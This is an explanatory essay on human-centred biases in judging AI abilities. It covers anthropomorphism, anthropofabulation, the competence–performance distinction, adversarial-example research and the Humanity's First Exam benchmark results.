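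## Human-centred error in judging machine concepts

People who judge machines can also make systematic mistakes. Anthropomorphism is attributing human qualities to a machine without sufficient evidence. Anthropocentric bias is judging a machine by human standards without a good reason for using them. On the norm-based account, both are biases because they depart from the norm of fitting conclusions to evidence. Psychologists who study animals have long guarded against anthropomorphism, but only recently began to take anthropocentric bias seriously. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that AI researchers should learn from these psychologists' experience.

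### An inflated picture of people

Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for a bias that combines a human-centred definition of a mental ability with an exaggerated idea of how well people perform. This bias can make an unfair experiment look fair. In some studies, human subjects sat on a familiar caregiver's lap, while chimpanzees faced strangers through Plexiglas. A researcher who assumes that human thinking needs no such support is unlikely to ask whether the caregiver's presence improved the human subjects' performance.

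Critics often complain that neural networks need far more examples than people do. Buckner thinks it might be fair to count an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as tens of thousands of examples rather than one. Buckner cites evidence that human vision works at roughly ten to twelve images a second, which makes 6,000 to 7,200 views in ten minutes, many of them from different angles. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming, which adds to the count.

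Some gaps remain even after this correction. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played more than 100 million games against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Lee would have had to replay each of his games 2,000 times in his head to match AlphaGo's total.

Critics also complain that nobody can interpret what happens inside a network. When Google researchers used feature visualization on one of their networks, they got strange blends such as "pig-snails" and "camel-birds". Buckner replies that a similar method produced equally strange pictures when researchers applied it to a neuron in a live monkey. People's explanations of their own decisions are also less reliable than they seem, since much research suggests that introspection does not give direct access to the causes of behaviour.

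Buckner is wary of critics who say that a network's learning is not "real" or "genuine". Some reserve "real learning" for agents that can use formal definitions to demonstrate what they have learned, as a mathematics student does in a proof. By that standard, children do not really learn to walk or talk.

A weakness that people share with networks can't be evidence that the two are different. It isn't evidence of a deep similarity either, and Buckner does not claim that it is. A brain and a network could both be hard to interpret for unrelated reasons.

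### Failures that hide an ability

Psychologists distinguish competence from performance to describe cases such as a student who passes a test by cheating, or one who knows the subject but fails because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define the terms in a way that also fits machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

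Researchers often apply this distinction when a language model does well on a test, asking whether it used a trick. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers rarely apply it when a model does badly. They call the resulting error auxiliary oversight, which means assuming that failure on a test always shows the ability is missing, when something else may have caused the failure.

The way we question a model can hide what it has learned. To test whether a model has learned that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not, we could show it both sentences and ask which is better, or check which one it assigns a higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared these methods and found that the probabilities often gave better results. Answering the question requires the model to judge grammar explicitly, which is a separate skill from keeping track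 of grammar.

Comparisons with people are especially prone to this problem. In the nested sentence "The actors that the boy near the cars watches are tall," "watches" has to agree with "boy", although "cars" is closer, and "are" has to agree with "actors" across the whole inner clause. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people handled difficult nested sentences better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no preparation for the task.

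In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2023), Andrew Lampinen reran the comparison with a few examples added to the models' prompts. Large language models then did as well as people or better, including on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had seen. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people may at first have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

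A handful of sentences is too little to learn English agreement from, so the models must have learned most of it before they saw the examples. The objection that the examples taught the task instead of revealing an existing ability also applies to the training that people received, which contained much more material than the models' prompts.

An obstacle to using an ability is harder to identify when it is close to the ability itself. In one kind of analogy problem, ABC becomes ABE, and the solver must change MNO in the same way, to MNQ. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that language models did worse when the problem used a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. That reply succeeds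 only if following an unfamiliar order is a separate skill from seeing the analogy. Buckner warns that competence can be defined in several ways, so a dispute about which definition matters can look like a dispute about the facts.

Millière and Rathkopf suggest looking inside the network to see whether the failure comes from parts that play no role when the network succeeds. If it does, the obstacle is separate from the ability. Without a test like this, a defender could excuse any failure by finding an obstacle afterwards. Lampinen avoided this by identifying a specific difference in the procedure, removing it and checking whether the models improved.

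Too little computation can also hide an ability. One experimental model can repeat its internal calculation any number of times before answering. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars but "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". With the same weights, the model selected "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

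The obstacle can even be something else the network has learned. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier interfered with its performance on new sums until further training removed them.

### Methods that people do not use

Nanda's network also illustrates the other error Millière and Rathkopf describe, which they call mechanistic chauvinism. This is the tendency to conclude that a machine lacks real competence because its method differs from the human one, however well the method works.

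The network treats numbers as rotations. Adding 9 and 7 on a twelve-hour clock this way means turning the hand nine twelfths of a circle and then another seven twelfths, which brings it to 4. Few people would do sums by calculating angles, but the method works for every pair of numbers, whereas a table of memorised answers works only for the pairs it contains. Millière and Rathkopf would credit the network, but not the table, with competence at addition, because they judge competence by how general and flexible a method is.

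### Adversarial examples as a test case

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a network give a wrong answer, such as a picture of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon. The alteration can be too faint for people to notice because a network adds up evidence from the whole picture. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. Suppose a unit gives every number a weight of 1 or −1. If we raise the numbers with positive weights by 1 and lower the rest by 1, the unit's sum rises by 3,072, slightly more than if we changed twelve of the numbers across their whole range.

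Many researchers took such errors as proof that networks had not learned the categories at all. In a passage Buckner quotes, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues compared a network to "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally occurring data".

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They chose a new class at random for each picture in a training set, altered the picture slightly until a trained network classified it as that class, and gave it that label. A photograph of a dog might still look like a dog to people but have the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with ordinary labels.

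In another version, they moved each class to one fixed alternative, so that all dogs might carry the label "frog". A network that learned from the dogs' visible shape would then call ordinary dogs frogs and score close to zero. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs, in per cent:

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10, ten classes | Part of ImageNet, nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
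| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered photographs, new class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered photographs, each class moved to a fixed alternative | 43.7 | 64.4 |

A person who studied these training pictures would learn nothing useful, or would learn the wrong names. In the harder version, networks trained on them still classified 43.7 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The faint alterations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the new class. With random classes, some of the accuracy might come from visible traces of a cat that the alteration added to the dog. That explanation is less convincing in the harder version, where every visible dog is evidence for the wrong class.

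Ilyas and colleagues also altered the training pictures to remove the features that made networks vulnerable. Networks trained on the altered pictures were less accurate on ordinary photographs, as one would expect if the removed features had been useful.

Buckner concludes that a network responding to an adversarial example may be detecting a predictive pattern that people miss because their senses are less acute, so its answer is not necessarily a mistake. Buckner adds that similar patterns might help explain how AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, outperformed human specialists. Rejecting such patterns only because people can't see them would be anthropocentric.

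In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), Buckner is more cautious and asks whether the features are real patterns in the world or artefacts of how networks process images. A lens flare, for example, is an artefact of the camera. It appears regularly in photographs taken towards the sun and can help predict where the sun is, but the scene itself contains no such bright disc. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues can't tell which the features are, because the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs. A pattern could predict "cat" throughout a collection because of cats' fur or because of how people photographed cats and compressed the files.

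Attackers can also manipulate these features easily, which is a reason to distrust them that has nothing to do with how people see. Researchers have shown that stickers on a stop sign can make a vision system classify it as a speed limit sign. An engineer who rejects the features for this reason is applying a safety norm, and would have the same objection if people were equally easy to fool. Millière and Rathkopf's own standard for competence requires a robust and general method. The features that Ilyas and colleagues found are fairly general, but they aren't robust against deliberate attack.

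### Whether people respond to the same features

The charge of chauvinism assumes that people and networks differ here, but some experiments suggest that they differ less than it seems. Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone studied "rubbish images", which look meaningless to people but which networks label with confidence. When people had to choose from a list of labels, they could predict the network's choice with high accuracy. The networks also had to choose from a list and could not answer "none of these". Buckner compares the images to an inkblot, which can look like a duck without anyone believing it is one.

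Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers challenged this result in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). They found that people agreed with networks much less, and less consistently, than the earlier study had suggested, and that the agreement depended on which pictures and labels the researchers chose.

Rubbish images also differ from the faint alterations that Ilyas and colleagues used. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues tested such alterations on people in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). Participants saw two versions of the same photograph, each altered to push a network towards a different class, and were asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. Neither looked like a cat, but people chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance. This held even when no colour value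 had changed by more than 2 on the scale from 0 to 255.

People therefore seem somewhat sensitive to these patterns. But a slight preference in a forced choice is very different from a confident wrong answer, and it doesn't show that people use the patterns to recognise cats in everyday life. The evidence so far best fits the view that people and networks can both pick up some of these features but weight them very differently.

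### Reasons to keep a human standard

Anthropomorphism can mislead both the people who use a system and those who study it. Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, describes how people expect an image classifier to work as their own vision does. Someone who labels an unfamiliar dog "Chesapeake Bay Retriever" probably knows a lot about dogs, since most people would just say "dog". A classifier trained on the ImageNet competition's classes can't answer "dog" and must name a breed, so its precise answer suggests an expertise and confidence that it may not have.

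People can make the same mistake when they interpret a model's exam results. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, includes a question about translating ancient Palmyrene script. A person who can do that has probably spent years studying ancient languages, so a correct answer is evidence of much wider knowledge. A model's correct answer does not support the same inference without further tests. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) calls the use of human ability tests to benchmark AI "fundamentally misleading".

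Millière and Rathkopf warn that looking inside a network does not remove the danger, because a familiar feature found there may have little effect on what the network does. They quote the philosopher Elliott Sober's remark that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism", which means testing for each error instead of adopting one to avoid the other. In linguistics, for example, some critics have dismissed language models as records of how people use language, without the competence behind it. Millière (2024) argues in *Language Models as Models of Language* that this may be premature, since researchers can control what a model learns from and intervene on its internal activity.

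A more principled defence of the human standard is that people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and language models learned from what people wrote, so human cognition is the only clear yardstick. Millière and Rathkopf accept human cognition as a starting point, because researchers need something to look for first and can begin with human abilities. But they deny that a machine must match the human case in every respect to have an ability. If the definition of memory mentioned neurons, for instance, no computer could have a memory, and no experiment would be relevant. They expect the categories to change as researchers learn more, perhaps until the new categories describe machines better than those of human psychology do.

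This reply works well for addition, because which sums are right doesn't depend on people. It is less decisive for abilities such as understanding a joke. If a system responded to jokes very differently from people, it would be hard to say why this counted as a different way of understanding jokes rather than a failure to understand them.

The human standard is most justified when a network is supposed to explain human vision. Researchers often call deep networks the best models of human vision because they predict people's errors and brain activity better than other models do. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues apply the human standard and argue that good predictions do not show that a network uses the same features as people. They also argue that networks explain almost none of the findings of psychological experiments, in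 which researchers vary one factor at a time to test a hypothesis.

When a network is meant to model human cognition, a difference from people counts against it, even if it makes the network more accurate, provided the difference concerns something the model is meant to explain. Buckner points out that nobody should fault a network for needing mains electricity, and that scientific models often reproduce only part of a phenomenon or an idealised version of it. A network could be a good model of how the brain recognises shapes even if it is a bad model of how children learn words.

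### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released a benchmark on 24 November 2026 that uses what people find easy as its standard. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 questions about elementary tasks. One question is how many of the front mugs in a picture of coffee mugs have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants.

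For each original question, the researchers required at least one of five AI models to give a wrong answer in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a leading model's failure would seem "logically absurd". This last criterion, which the researchers call "Shock Value", partly measures people's expectations. Failing to count mugs seems absurd in a system that can do advanced mathematics because a person who could do the mathematics could also count the mugs.

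The exam left out questions that all five models answered correctly every time, so it can't show how often models fail at everyday tasks in general. An exam made of questions that are easy for models and hard for people would give the opposite result. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual tasks that people find easy, says that researchers should establish, independently of how models perform, whether people can solve a task.

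The top five of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the human raters, whose abilities set the standard, averaged less, at 90.8 per cent on a single attempt, although every original question in the final set had been answered correctly by at least three of four raters.

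The exam's main score is much stricter. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each, which makes 16 correct answers. The top five averaged 85.8 per cent. It would be unfair to compare this with the raters' 90.8 per cent, which required only one correct answer at a time. If a rater's mistakes fell at random, that accuracy would produce 16 correct answers in a row only about 21 per cent of the time:

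0.908¹⁶ ≈ 0.21

People's mistakes probably don't fall at random, so their true score could be much higher. The models' mistakes don't either. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, got 97.8 per cent of single answers right, which would give a family score of about 70 per cent if its errors were random. It actually scored 92.4 per cent, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families.

These comparisons also depend on which people are tested. SimpleBench, an earlier test of everyday reasoning, has a human baseline of 83.7 per cent, based on only nine participants. Its makers have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model tested.

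There is still a good reason to hold models to a high standard on easy tasks, even if people do no better. If a program gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 25-step task without a mistake less than half the time. Someone deciding whether to rely on it needs to know this. How easy people find a task matters mainly because users are unlikely to check answers to questions that seem trivial. The standard is then reliability, which a model could meet by methods quite unlike a person's.

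The results also bear on the difference between competence and performance. When one success in four attempts was enough, the top five models scored 100 per cent, so they were not completely unable to do the tasks they failed. Extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with pictures, which suggests that too little computation explains some of the textual errors but fewer of the visual ones. Visual errors made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers, while 58 per cent of the questions (316 of 544) had pictures, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

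*HumanSightBench* cautions that failures on such tasks show a gap in ability but not its cause. A model that miscounts the mugs might lack a usable concept of steam, or it might have one but miss a faint wisp in a small picture. Researchers could find out which by enlarging the picture or asking about one mug at a time.
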